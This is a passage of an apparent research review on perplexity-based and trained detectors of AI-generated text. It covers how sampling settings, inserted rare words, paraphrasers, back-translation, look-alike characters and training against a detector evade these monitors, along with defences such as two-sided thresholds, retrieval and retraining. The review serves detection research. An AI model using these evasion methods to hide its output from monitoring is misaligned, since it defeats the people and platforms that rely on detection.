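| Temperature 1.0 | 38 | not reported | not reported |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.167 |
| Mildest repetition penalty | 108 | 0.071 | 0.444 |

Low temperatures made the text far more predictable than human writing, and both detectors did well. Earlier studies had found that other settings that favor likely tokens also help detectors. *DetectGPT* (2023) reports that top-p and top-k sampling make detection easier on average, because they remove the improbable tokens that would make a text look human. In tests by Bao and colleagues, average log-probability reached an AUROC of 0.98 at a temperature of 0.8, compared with 0.87 without such a setting.

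The small rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 causes a large jump in perplexity because a vocabulary contains a huge number of unsuitable tokens, each with a tiny probability. Suppose that at some position 10,000 of them share 5% of the probability and one sensible token has the other 95%. A temperature of 1.1 raises the unsuitable tokens' share to about 14%, and a temperature of 1.3 raises it to about 47%. Each strange word also makes the next prediction less certain, which makes further errors more likely. One sample at a temperature of 1.2 starts as a scientific abstract and soon turns into unrelated words and scraps of code.

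The mean perplexities are rough because a few extreme texts can dominate them. Top-k sampling gave a mean of 16.0 when it kept the 50 most likely tokens and 9.6 when it kept 75, although keeping more tokens should, if anything, raise perplexity.

### What an AUROC near zero hides

With an AUROC of 0.02, Binoculars still separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly, but it ranked them in reverse. Flipping the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.98.

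The reversal follows from how Binoculars compares a text with its baseline. If a model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the sampler uses these unchanged, the average surprisal is 0.72 bits, which is the expected value. At a temperature of 0.5 it falls to 0.44 bits, or 0.61 times the expected value, and at a temperature of 2 it rises to 0.99 bits, or 1.37 times. Human texts average about 1 on Binoculars, so raising the temperature moves the score of machine text into the human range and then above it. Text above the range passes because Binoculars flags only low scores.

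Dubois and colleagues mention the remedy in a figure caption, where they describe a second threshold that flags scores above the human range. The main result therefore shows a flaw in how the score is used more than in the score itself. *MAGE* (2023) had already described detectors with this flaw. They classed high-perplexity text as human, and the machine texts they missed had a higher average perplexity than the ones they caught.

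Adding a second threshold makes the monitor less sensitive at the low end, because it has to divide its allowance of false alarms between the two ends. Suppose human scores follow a bell curve and the monitor may flag 1% of human texts. If it uses the whole allowance at the low end, it catches 75% of machine texts whose scores center three standard deviations below the human average, and practically none of those that center three above. If it uses half the allowance at each end, it catches 66% of both. The second threshold is therefore worthwhile for a monitor that doesn't know the sampler's settings.

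Some detectors can already reject text that resembles neither human nor machine writing. La Cava and Tagarelli fit one distribution to the perplexity features of human texts and another to those of machine texts, then compare how well each matches a new text. If neither matches well, an optional check rejects the text. They suggest a limit that would reject about 1% of normal texts. The check doesn't prove that a machine wrote a text, but it prevents gibberish from passing as human.

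A second threshold would not make Fast-DetectGPT effective against the repetition penalty. At the mildest level its AUROC was 0.44, and reversing the ranking would raise this only to 0.56. Dubois and colleagues show that its scores for human and AI text overlap almost completely. The penalized text was also much more readable than the high-temperature samples. Their example is a fairly coherent abstract with some odd passages and an invented word, "constraintigraph". Binoculars, however, had an AUROC of 0.07 on the same texts, so it would still have caught most of them with an upper threshold. *RAID* had already found that repetition penalties significantly reduce detectability, though it tested only one level.

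### Settings that land in the human range

Machine scores that fall within the human range are a more serious problem for detectors than scores that overshoot it. Dubois and colleagues measured variety of vocabulary to find settings that produce text resembling human writing. One of their measures is the average number of words a text runs before the share of different words drops below 72%. The average was 95 words for human texts, 28 for machine texts at a temperature of 0.5, and 685 for machine texts at 1.1.

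The closest match was η-sampling, which discards tokens below a minimum probability that depends on how uncertain the model is. At its loosest setting, it produced texts averaging 93 words, on which Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.77 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.78. The figures were 0.92 and 0.84 with top-k sampling from the 100 most likely tokens, and 0.87 and 0.84 with the loosest version of typical sampling. All six figures are above 0.5, so reversing the detectors' rankings would lower them.

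Binoculars' AUROC must also pass through 0.5 somewhere between temperatures of 0.9 and 1.1, probably near 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Human and machine texts could still have different scores at that point. If half the machine texts scored below every human text and the other half above, the AUROC would be 0.5, but a rule with two thresholds would catch them all. Dubois and colleagues did not test such a rule, so their figures don't show how much of the loss it would recover.

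*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found the same weakness in other models. It tested detectors on text from 11 models, generated both by sampling and by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.43 on sampled text from MPT, an older open model. That drop was three times as large as the one caused by the most effective deliberate attack on Binoculars in the study. The weak results came from sampled text from older base models, and every perfect score came from greedy decoding. Testing a detector only on chat models may therefore miss the texts it fails to detect.

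Base models are easier to catch with some sampling settings than with others, partly because of how samplers discard tokens. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) looked up where human writers' words ranked in the predictions of five open models. A sampler limited to the ten most probable tokens could not have produced 18% of the tokens that people chose, and a limit of 50 ruled out 8%. In a separate test with GPT-2, the limit of ten ruled out 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but 12% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of".

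Allowing more low-probability tokens doesn't always make text harder to detect. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested samplers, including η-sampling, that exclude tokens below a minimum probability. For Qwen2-7B, the loosest of these lowered a simple classifier's AUROC by 0.14 compared with ordinary top-p sampling. Results for the older GPT-2 XL were mixed, and some settings made its text easier to detect.

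### Disagreement between the scoring models

Binoculars copes poorly with unusual text, even though it corrects for unusual subjects. To find out why, Dubois and colleagues compared AUROCs across settings. Detection got worse as the scoring model became less certain about the next token (correlation −0.91 for Binoculars) and as the two scoring models' predictions moved apart (−0.85). They conclude that both detectors treat disagreement between the models as a sign of human writing. A base model and its instruction-tuned version agree closely on ordinary machine text, but less so on text full of odd tokens. This would explain why such closely related pairs work best.

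The correlations don't establish the cause, however. In the Binoculars formula, disagreement increases the baseline, which by itself would push the score toward the machine side. The score rises only if the surprise of the text's tokens grows faster than the baseline. The paper's main comparison also understates how closely perplexity tracks Binoculars' AUROC. The correlation between them was only −0.46, but a handful of enormous values distorts that figure. When the settings are ranked instead, the correlation is −0.94, close to the −0.98 for the model's uncertainty.

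Dubois and colleagues tried to fix the detectors by replacing the main scoring model's predictions with an average over all 37 settings. Accuracy improved slightly where the detectors already worked, for instance from 0.77 to 0.80 for Binoculars on the loosest η-sampling. The detectors still failed on text generated with high temperatures or repetition penalties.

### A classifier trained on mixed settings

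The trained classifier did much better, provided that its training texts were varied enough. When trained only on low-temperature text, it classified 95% of low-temperature cases correctly but only 63% of high-temperature ones. When trained only on high-temperature text, it classified 95% of high-temperature cases correctly but only 52% of low-temperature ones, which is hardly better than guessing. Training on a mixture of all the settings gave at least 95% accuracy on each.

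This includes the settings whose output most resembles human writing, so a detector could still have found a large difference. Binoculars missed much of it because its score reduces the text to a single ratio.

Dubois and colleagues then replaced the BBC News articles that made up the human part of the test with news articles from another collection. Average accuracy fell to 72%. If half the texts in this test were human and the classifier still recognized nearly all the machine ones, it must have wrongly flagged about half of the human articles, which would make it useless to an editor however well it handled changes in temperature. The new articles were ordinary journalism, though only about a tenth of the classifier's training texts were news. The researchers suspect that the classifier had mostly learned the peculiarities of its human examples.

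### Chat models at ordinary temperatures

Llama-3.2-3B is small and had no instruction tuning, which probably makes it unusually sensitive to temperature. Chat models tend to assign much more probability to the most likely next token. If the 10,000 unsuitable tokens in the earlier example shared only 0.1% of the probability, a temperature of 1.1 would raise their share to 0.4%.

Tests within the normal range of temperatures have found modest effects. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) regenerated 1,000 documents with Llama-3.1-8B at three temperatures. The accuracy of its style-based classifier fell from 82.2% at temperature 0.3 to 79.5% at 1.0. *Learn-to-Distance* (2026) trained a detector on text from three temperatures and tested it on text from three others. The detector did nearly as well as when the training and test temperatures matched.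 *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that more random sampling from OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct made detection harder for every method it tested. The first two studies did not test temperatures above 1.0, where Dubois and colleagues found the reversals.

The most recent commercial models in this research appear in work by Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*. On scientific texts by GPT-5, average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.73 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.82, even without a disguise. The better of their own two detectors reached 0.94. They then varied GPT-5's temperature, its top-p limit and a frequency penalty, which discourages repeated tokens in much the same way as a repetition penalty. The older detectors lost accuracy noticeably as the penalty increased, while the new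 ones stayed fairly stable. (The data sets in the study contain only 150 human texts each.)

### Making up the average with rare words

Guo and colleagues score only the least probable 15% of a text's tokens, because common phrases look much the same whoever writes them. In one collection of news texts, a scoring model gave the rarest tokens an average probability of 0.0016 in human writing and 0.0155 in text by Llama 3. The averages for the other tokens were proportionally much closer, at 0.38 and 0.52. In their tests on an older open model, averaging log-probability over only the rare tokens instead of all tokens raised AUROC by about 25 points.

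One way to disguise a predictable text is to scatter rare words through it, but this takes many rare words. The human average in Dubois and colleagues' data is a perplexity of 14.3, or 3.84 bits per token. (Garcés Arias and colleagues found about 3.9 bits for other human texts, with a different scoring model.) A machine text of 100 tokens that averages 2 bits per token has 200 bits and needs another 184 to match that human average. Replacing a typical token with one of 12 bits, which has a probability of about 1 in 4,000, adds 10 bits. The writer would therefore need about 18 such tokens, or one in every five or six.

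Less extreme words do less damage individually, but the writer needs more of them:

| Surprisal of each replacement | Probability | Replacements needed in 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 1 in 64 | 46 |
| 8 bits | 1 in 256 | 31 |
| 12 bits | 1 in 4,096 | 18 |
| 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 | 13 |

At 6 bits, the writer is replacing almost half the text, effectively rewriting it. At 12 bits, a 20-token sentence would contain three or four words that few readers would expect. For example, "The committee met on Tuesday to discuss the budget" might become "The committee yodeled on Tuesday to marinate the budget". The real number could be somewhat lower because a strange word usually makes the words after it less predictable too, but this also shows how much it disturbs the text.

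Even if the disguised text matches the average surprisal of human text exactly, its spread is wrong. It has 18 tokens bunched around 12 bits and 82 that still look like a chatbot's, whereas surprisal in human text varies more gradually. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that 73% to 78% of human tokens were among the model's five most probable, about a fifth ranked between 6th and 100th, and only 4% to 7% ranked lower. A monitor that measures the whole distribution of surprisal, or checks short windows, could detect the shortage of moderately surprising tokens. A detector like Guo and colleagues' would also need an upper limit on rarity, because checking only whether the rare tokens are rare enough would miss this shortage.

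The rare words also can't get the text past every monitor at once. Suppose the original text scored 0.7 on Binoculars, which puts its baseline at about 2.9 bits. If the baseline stayed there, 18 rare tokens would raise the score to about 1.3, close to that of random tokens. Nine would bring it to the human average of 1, but the text's average surprisal would then be only 2.9 bits, so a plain perplexity monitor would still flag it as too predictable. A writer could avoid this conflict only by also making the rest of the text less predictable, as people do without trying.

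### Detectability and quality

A student or propagandist can't use a disguise that ruins the text, but most of these experiments measured only detection. Dubois and colleagues give examples of the loss of quality but don't score it. Garcés Arias and colleagues compared their classifier's results with 300 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, and found almost no relationship between how good a text was and how machine-like it looked. Beam search, a method that favors the most probable sequences, produced the most detectable text and had the lowest average rating, 2.0. Contrastive search, which penalizes words that resemble the text so far, averaged 2.3, compared with 3.26 for human writing. At one contrastive search setting, the classifier's AUROC was only 0.53, but we can't tell whether the text at that setting was readable because the average rating covers many settings.

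Their classifier also shows that a monitor can catch incoherent text if it recognizes both repetition and incoherence as signs of machine writing. Using only average surprisal and the variety of word sequences, the classifier gave a repetitive passage a 1.00 probability of being machine-written, and a passage of broken words and stray symbols a probability of 0.88.

To settle the question, a test would have to use current frontier models, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the newest commercial models in these studies, already have several successors. It would vary the settings that users can change and apply lower and upper thresholds that together flag no more than 1% of human texts from sources not used to develop the detector. Readers who didn't know the settings would rate every text. Changing the sampling settings would work as a disguise if it brought most of a model's answers between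 the two thresholds and readers liked them as much as its normal answers. If ratings collapsed before most answers fell between the thresholds, changing these settings alone would pose little threat to the monitor.

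## Does paraphrasing remove the statistical trace?

Paraphrasing keeps a text's meaning but changes its wording, which is all that a perplexity monitor measures. In 2023, one pass through a paraphrasing model hid most machine text from several detectors. In a 2026 test, the best detector caught about two-thirds of the text from that same paraphraser, partly because a paraphraser is also a language model and its output has statistical patterns of its own.

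### Why new wording changes the score

Rare words and ordinary synonyms both raise a text's average surprisal. If an editor replaces two 1-bit words with 6-bit synonyms in a ten-token sentence that averages 2 bits per token, the perplexity doubles from 4 to 8, though a reader would hardly notice a change in meaning.

Machine text is especially sensitive to such edits because it has more highly predictable words to replace. *Attacking Only Half the Data* measured this by swapping about a fifth of the words in human and machine texts for synonyms. The machine texts' Binoculars scores moved toward the human side more than twice as far as the human texts' scores did. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, the share of machine texts caught fell from 74% to 30% for Binoculars and from 69% to 22% for Fast-DetectGPT. Two trained classifiers, which don't score token probabilities,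 lost much less, but they had caught less than a quarter of the machine texts before the swaps.

A paraphrasing model can also merge, split and reorder sentences. It draws every token from its own probabilities, given the original text. The monitor's scoring model doesn't have the original, so it assigns low probability to some of the new choices. But the paraphraser also tends to choose likely words, which moves the score back toward the range typical of machine text. The effect depends on the original text, the paraphraser and the detector.

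### The 2023 experiments

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built a paraphraser called DIPPER, with 11 billion parameters. They trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same novels, so each pair told the same story in different words. They then had three language models write 300-token passages, paraphrased each passage once, and set every detector to flag 1% of human texts. The results for GPT-2 XL were:

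| Detector | Caught before paraphrasing | Caught after the heaviest paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 1.2% |
| RankGen | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Watermark | 100% | 57.2% |

The watermark is a deliberate bias in the model's choice of words, which the model's provider can test for. RankGen, a model that scores how well a passage continues a prompt, caught more text after paraphrasing, probably because the paraphrases were worse continuations. By an automatic measure of similarity, 94% of the paraphrases kept the meaning at least as well as a typical human paraphrase does.

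Most of these detectors performed poorly even on text that had not been paraphrased. DetectGPT caught only 14% of the unaltered passages from OPT-13B, a larger model, and none of those from GPT-3.5. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. The figures are therefore little evidence of how paraphrasing would affect stronger detectors such as Binoculars.

Sadasivan and colleagues got a similar result with a much smaller paraphraser, which rewrote one sentence at a time. On 1,000 passages from a version of GPT-2, DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.598. (The paper's introduction gives 0.252, which doesn't match the experiment it describes later.) OpenAI's trained detector for GPT-2 text did better, still catching about 92% of the paraphrased passages at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 80% when the attacker could try ten paraphrases of each passage on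 the detector and keep the best.

They also fed paraphrases back into the paraphraser, for up to five rounds. With DIPPER, mean perplexity rose from 5.2 to 7.7 after one round and to 8.7 after five. These equal 2.4, 2.9 and 3.1 bits per token, so most of the increase came in the first round. Human raters gave 70% of all the DIPPER paraphrases a 4 or 5 out of 5 for keeping the content, but only 61% of those from the fifth round. A model answering questions about the passages was right 95.5% of the time after five rounds, compared with 97% before, so the facts mostly survived.

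*On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) treats repeated paraphrasing as a random walk from one wording to another and proves that it can approach the distribution of human text, but the proof uses examples of human writing to guide the rewriting. Without such examples, repeated paraphrasing may only move the text toward phrasing the paraphraser tends to produce.

### What a developer can look up

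Krishna and colleagues propose that the provider of a chatbot store every answer and let people check suspect texts against the collection. A program finds the stored answer most similar to the suspect text and flags the text if the similarity is above a threshold. Paraphrasing an answer doesn't change the stored copy, and the paraphrase usually keeps enough of the names and vocabulary to resemble it closely.

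Ordinary keyword search worked better than comparing numerical summaries of meaning. In a store of 9,000 answers from three models, keyword search found 95% of the most heavily paraphrased GPT-2 XL answers, while comparing meanings found 75%. The largest test used stores of 15 million passages, again at a 1% false positive rate. The search caught 97.3% of paraphrased passages modeled on old books and 80.4% of those modeled on Wikipedia.

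A larger store is more likely to contain something similar to a human text by chance, which makes detection harder. When the store grew from 1 million to 15 million passages, detection fell by only one percentage point on the book passages but by almost ten on the Wikipedia ones. A service that answers millions of requests a day would pass 15 million within days. Short texts are also harder to detect. The search caught less than a quarter of paraphrases when given only 20 tokens, and needed about 50 to do well.

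The impossibility theorem covers detectors that see only the text, so it doesn't limit this defense, which also uses the provider's record of what its model wrote. But Sadasivan and colleagues found that five rounds of paraphrasing reduced the search's accuracy from nearly 100% to about 60%. They also showed that a malicious teacher could frame a student by asking the chatbot to paraphrase the student's own essay. The provider would store the paraphrase, and the search would then flag the original essay as a match. This worked every time in their experiment. The date of the stored paraphrase would clear the student only if the student could prove that the essay was older.

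Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that a public search tool might leak private conversations and that the method can't cover open models, which people can run on their own computers without leaving a record. A school would also need every major provider to offer a search. A developer that monitors its own outgoing traffic is in a stronger position than a school, because its monitor scores each answer before anyone outside can rewrite it.

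### Ten methods in eleven languages

Macko, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection*, tested ten ways of disguising machine text against 37 detectors. They used news articles in 11 languages, about 8,000 by people and 66,000 by eight language models. Their main measure was the success rate, meaning how often a disguise made a detector miss a text it had previously caught. The figures below cover text from the three best models, and only detectors that worked reasonably well on undisguised text.

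| Method | Average success, 11 languages | Success in English |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters, broad version | 57% | 77% |
| Look-alike characters, limited version | 44% | 58% |
| Pegasus paraphraser | 34% | 19% |
| Back-translation, two systems | 21% and 21% | 31% and 21% |
| DIPPER | 20% | 16% |
| Targeted word changes, two programs | 17% and 3% | 30% and 11% |
| ChatGPT paraphrase | 10% | 13% |
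| Synonyms from an English dictionary | 7% | 41% |

Back-translation, which means turning a text into another language and back, was about twice as successful as a plain request to ChatGPT for a paraphrase, although a more elaborate request might have done better. The detectors used the thresholds that best separated human from machine text in each language, rather than ones that kept false positives at a fixed low rate. The table therefore doesn't show how the methods would do against a monitor that flags only 1% of human texts.

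The most successful method keeps the wording and replaces letters with nearly identical ones from other alphabets, so the page looks the same but the detector receives different tokens. A monitor can undo most of this by converting the characters back before it scores the text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, this restored detection to between 86% and 104% of its normal level. Converting characters can't recover the original wording of a paraphrase.

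Success rates also don't show whether the disguised text is usable. After three people read samples of the output, Macko and colleagues dropped Pegasus and DIPPER from their later experiments as unusable across languages. Both are English paraphrasers and sometimes changed the language of the text. Pegasus's average success rate of 34% therefore doesn't measure how well good paraphrasing would disguise text.

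The remaining eight methods lowered the AUROC of statistical detectors, the group that includes perplexity scores, by 12% on average, compared with 9% for classifiers that the researchers trained on the same collection of news and 7% for ready-made classifiers. The margins of error are wide enough that the differences between these groups could be due to chance. The study didn't include Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT.

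### Retraining on disguised text

A developer of detectors can add disguised texts to the training examples. Macko and colleagues did this with their multilingual classifiers, using either one method of disguise or all eight. The table gives the average AUROC on each kind of test text:

| Test text | No disguised text in training | All eight methods | Back-translation only | ChatGPT paraphrases only | Look-alike characters only |
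|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.937 | 0.914 | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.927 |
| Back-translation | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.902 | 0.891 |
| ChatGPT paraphrase | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.959 | 0.913 |
| Look-alike characters | 0.858 | 0.976 | 0.822 | 0.818 | 0.990 |

Training on ChatGPT's paraphrases raised the AUROC on such paraphrases to 0.959, higher than the original classifiers achieved on unaltered text. The paraphrases evidently had features a classifier could learn. The training also raised AUROC from 0.906 to 0.921 on text from one of the two back-translation systems, but did not help with the other.

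Training on all eight methods at once gave the best average, almost entirely because it fixed the problem with look-alike characters, but it slightly lowered performance on paraphrases, back-translations and unaltered text. An operator who expects paraphrases would therefore do better training on paraphrases than on a general mixture.

A plain perplexity monitor can't be retrained this way because it has no training examples. Its operator can only move the threshold or train a classifier on the surprisal of each token. Classifiers also need the retraining. *ARB* (2026), a collection of rewritten texts for testing detectors, cites an experiment by Mady and colleagues on ChatGPT answers that had been translated, summarized or paraphrased. Classifiers that were nearly perfect on ordinary answers lost 12 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, averaged over human and machine texts.

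### Contests between detectors and disguises

PAN, a workshop series on text forensics, runs a yearly contest in detecting AI-generated text, called Voight-Kampff. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which 24 teams submitted detectors. The organizers tested the detectors on text from 14 language models, some of it disguised, and on texts from five other teams that tried to fool them.

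| System | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Binoculars with Llama 3.1 | 26.3% | 17.3% |

The winner was a 14-billion-parameter language model that Macko had trained as a classifier, partly on text with look-alike characters. Binoculars did worse than a simple classifier based on the frequency of words and phrases. The organizers had set Binoculars' threshold for overall accuracy instead of a low false positive rate, which explains some of its false alarms. The number of systems using perplexity fell from 11 in 2024 to three in 2025.

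DIPPER was the most effective disguise the organizers tried themselves, and even the winning detector missed 42% of DIPPER's texts. But the organizers couldn't get satisfactory text from DIPPER, which often produced long runs of spaces and punctuation, and sometimes what looked like random tokens. The 42% therefore partly reflects how the detector handled damaged text. None of the organizers' other disguises affected the winning detector.

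Among the texts from the outside teams, back-translations evaded detection most often. Averaged over all the detectors, 61% of one team's back-translations and 63% of another's went undetected, while the detectors wrongly flagged 15% of the human texts in the same part of the test. Only 28% of the second team's earlier version had gone undetected, so small differences in how a team applies a method can matter a great deal. Each set contained just 22 texts, and the averages include some very weak detectors.

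The 2026 contest again covers disguised text. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) also announces a contest for watermarks that survive automatic rewriting, and cites the limits of detection as a reason many AI companies now use watermarks. One team in the detection contest left out every feature tied to a particular language model. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) explains that in a related task, such features had separated the training texts well but never appeared in texts on other subjects. A detector that has learned the patterns of one paraphraser could fail in the same way on text from another.

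### When rewriting helps the detector

*Attacking Only Half the Data* retested DIPPER in 2026 on nine detectors, and AUROC went up for five of them. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, however, all nine caught fewer machine texts:

| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% |
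| Average log-probability | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% |

Paraphrasing made the machine texts' scores more alike, so AUROC could rise even as the detector caught fewer texts at the strict threshold. Texts that had looked human moved toward the machine range, which raised AUROC. Others that had been clearly machine-like dropped just below the threshold and were missed.

Paraphrasing also made human writing look machine-made. After DIPPER rewrote the human texts, Binoculars flagged 14% of them and the version of Fast-DetectGPT in the table flagged 20%. When DIPPER paraphrased both the human and the machine texts, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.81 for Binoculars and from 0.83 to 0.73 for Fast-DetectGPT, so some of the difference between human and machine writing survived.

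A monitor can paraphrase every text before scoring it, so that an attacker doesn't control the final wording. In a test on 100 human and 100 machine texts, this lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81, because the new wording reflected the monitor's paraphraser more than the original author.

*IdeaLens* (2026) found a stronger version of the same effect. It condensed 1,000 documents, half of them by people, into outlines and had a model paraphrase the outlines. The commercial detector Pangram 4 then labeled almost all the paraphrased outlines of human documents as AI. A detector that examined the ideas instead of the wording could still separate the two groups. Pangram was right that a machine had produced the wording, but its label would mislead a teacher who allows help with phrasing and wants to know whose ideas are in an essay.

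Some trained classifiers have also detected machine text after it was rewritten. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) had a small Mistral model rewrite machine texts three times to make them sound more human, and a trained classifier still detected 95% of them. They conclude that the rewriting made the texts easier to detect, but in their results the average score fell slightly, from 0.9999 to 0.9491. The classifier also flagged 76% of formal human texts. At a threshold strict enough to avoid those errors, it detected only 1.2% of machine texts, so the 95% doesn't show that the classifier would be usable as a monitor.

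Their explanation is that rewriting increased the variety of verbs, which was already above the human level. The share of different verbs rose from 0.77 to 0.92, compared with 0.57 in human texts. However, the rewritten texts contained only 18 verbs on average, down from 50 before rewriting, while the human texts contained 62. Shorter texts repeat fewer words, so part of the increase probably comes from the change in length.

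These results cover general-purpose rewriters, but *Attacking Only Half the Data* cites 2025 and 2026 studies in which tools built for evasion did far better. A commercial "humanizer" lowered Binoculars' F1 score, which reflects both missed texts and false alarms, from 0.75 to 0.55. A rewriter trained to avoid detection cut the average detection rate to 0.1% at a false positive rate of 1%.

### A test with all three conditions

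A convincing test would fix a low false positive rate, check that the paraphrases keep their meaning, and retrain the detector on paraphrased text. None of the main experiments did all three:

| Study | Low, fixed false positive rate | Quality of the rewritten text | Retraining on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | 1% | Human and automatic checks | No |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | 1% for many results | Human and automatic checks | No |
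| Macko and colleagues | No | Human and automatic checks | Yes |
| Bevendorff and colleagues, 2025 contest | Reported but not fixed | DIPPER's text was often damaged | Left to the contestants |
| *Attacking Only Half the Data* | 1% | Automatic check | No |
| Creanga and Dinu | No | Not measured directly | No |

The retrained detector would also have to be tested on paraphrasers that weren't in its training data, since a real attacker can choose a new one. The testers should paraphrase human texts as well, and decide beforehand whether a machine-reworded human text counts as human. If the detector still caught most of the machine text, paraphrasing would merely replace one recognizable trace with another. If it failed with each new paraphraser, outsiders would have no dependable way to detect reworded text, and only a developer with a record of the original answers might still be able to trace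 it.

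## Can a model be trained to write like a human?

Training can change a model so that its first draft gets past a detector without paraphrasing. Researchers have repeatedly done this against the detector they trained the model to beat. Getting past detectors not used in training is harder, and the successes so far have mostly been on short, single texts.

### Training against one detector

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, started with Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, and trained it to favor whichever of its own texts a chosen detector scored as more human. When they used OpenAI's RoBERTa-large classifier, its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.63. The model's perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 8.7 to 9.0, so it still predicted human writing almost as well as before. (That figure measures damage to the model. A monitor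 would measure the perplexity of the model's output, which is a different thing.)

Some of the effect carried over to other detectors. The table shows the AUROC of four detectors before training and after training against one of three:

| Detector | Before | Trained against RoBERTa-large | Trained against log-probability | Trained against DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
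| RoBERTa-base | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Average log-probability | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Training against one RoBERTa classifier also fooled the other, similar one, but had no effect on DetectGPT. Training against average log-probability, which is essentially a plain perplexity monitor, left both classifiers as accurate as before. It mostly reversed the perplexity monitor's ranking, as happened to Binoculars on high-temperature text. The monitor's score fell from 0.69 to 0.32, so flipping its ranking would bring the score back up to 0.68.

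With the weakest limit on how far the model could drift from its original state, GPTZero's AUROC fell to 0.06, but the writing became incoherent. One sample began as a neuroscience abstract and then switched to British battalions at Singapore. With a moderate limit, GPT-4 slightly preferred the trained model's text to the original model's, while human raters slightly preferred the original's.

Nicks and colleagues trained a small chat model to write stories that would evade the commercial detector Originality. After two rounds of training, the share of stories Originality caught fell from 89% to 23% at a strict false positive rate of 1%. They concluded that people should stop relying on detectors, since anyone could train a model to evade the next one too.

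### What a style detector measures

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, repeated this kind of training and added a detector that uses writing style. It relies on a style representation, a neural network that turns a document into a vector, or list of numbers. Developers train the network on texts by many people, most of whom wrote few documents, so that two documents by the same person get similar vectors even if their subjects differ. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

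$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The detector then checks how close a new text's vector lies to those of known machine texts. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested it on short Reddit comments from three open models and averaged the AUROCs:

| Training | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Detector using meaning | Detector using style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
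| Against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Against the style detector | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars were already weak on such short texts, and training again roughly reversed their results, since reversing a detector's output turns a score of 0.35 into 0.65. The style detector's results hardly changed, even when the model was trained to evade it.

The style detector had an advantage because Rivera Soto and colleagues gave it 100 examples of text from the unaltered model, while Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars got none. To check whether the examples alone explained the result, they gave the same 100 to a detector that compares meaning instead of style, and it never scored above 0.67 in these tests. A school or platform could collect 100 answers from a public chatbot, but not from a model that someone keeps private.

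Examples from a different model worked nearly as well. On a stricter version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates up to 1%, the style detector scored between 0.81 and 0.92 with examples from the model under test, and between 0.75 and 0.91 with examples from another model. Chat models apparently share many stylistic features, but all the models in that test were small and recent, and two of the three came from the same family.

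### Why "human" is a poor target

Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that training a model to sound generally human is an ill-posed problem, because people don't all write the same way. A model can learn to write less like a machine without writing like any particular person.

Suppose half of all writers use a contraction such as "don't" in 95% of the places where they could, and the other half in 5%. A model trained to match the human average of 50% would use about 10 contractions in a text with 20 opportunities, whereas people would nearly always use fewer than 5 or more than 15. A detector that checks only the average would miss this difference, but one that flags every text with 5 to 15 contractions would catch about 99% of the machine texts and wrongly flag only 0.3% of the human ones. The difference would disappear if the model imitated one writer's 95% rate instead.

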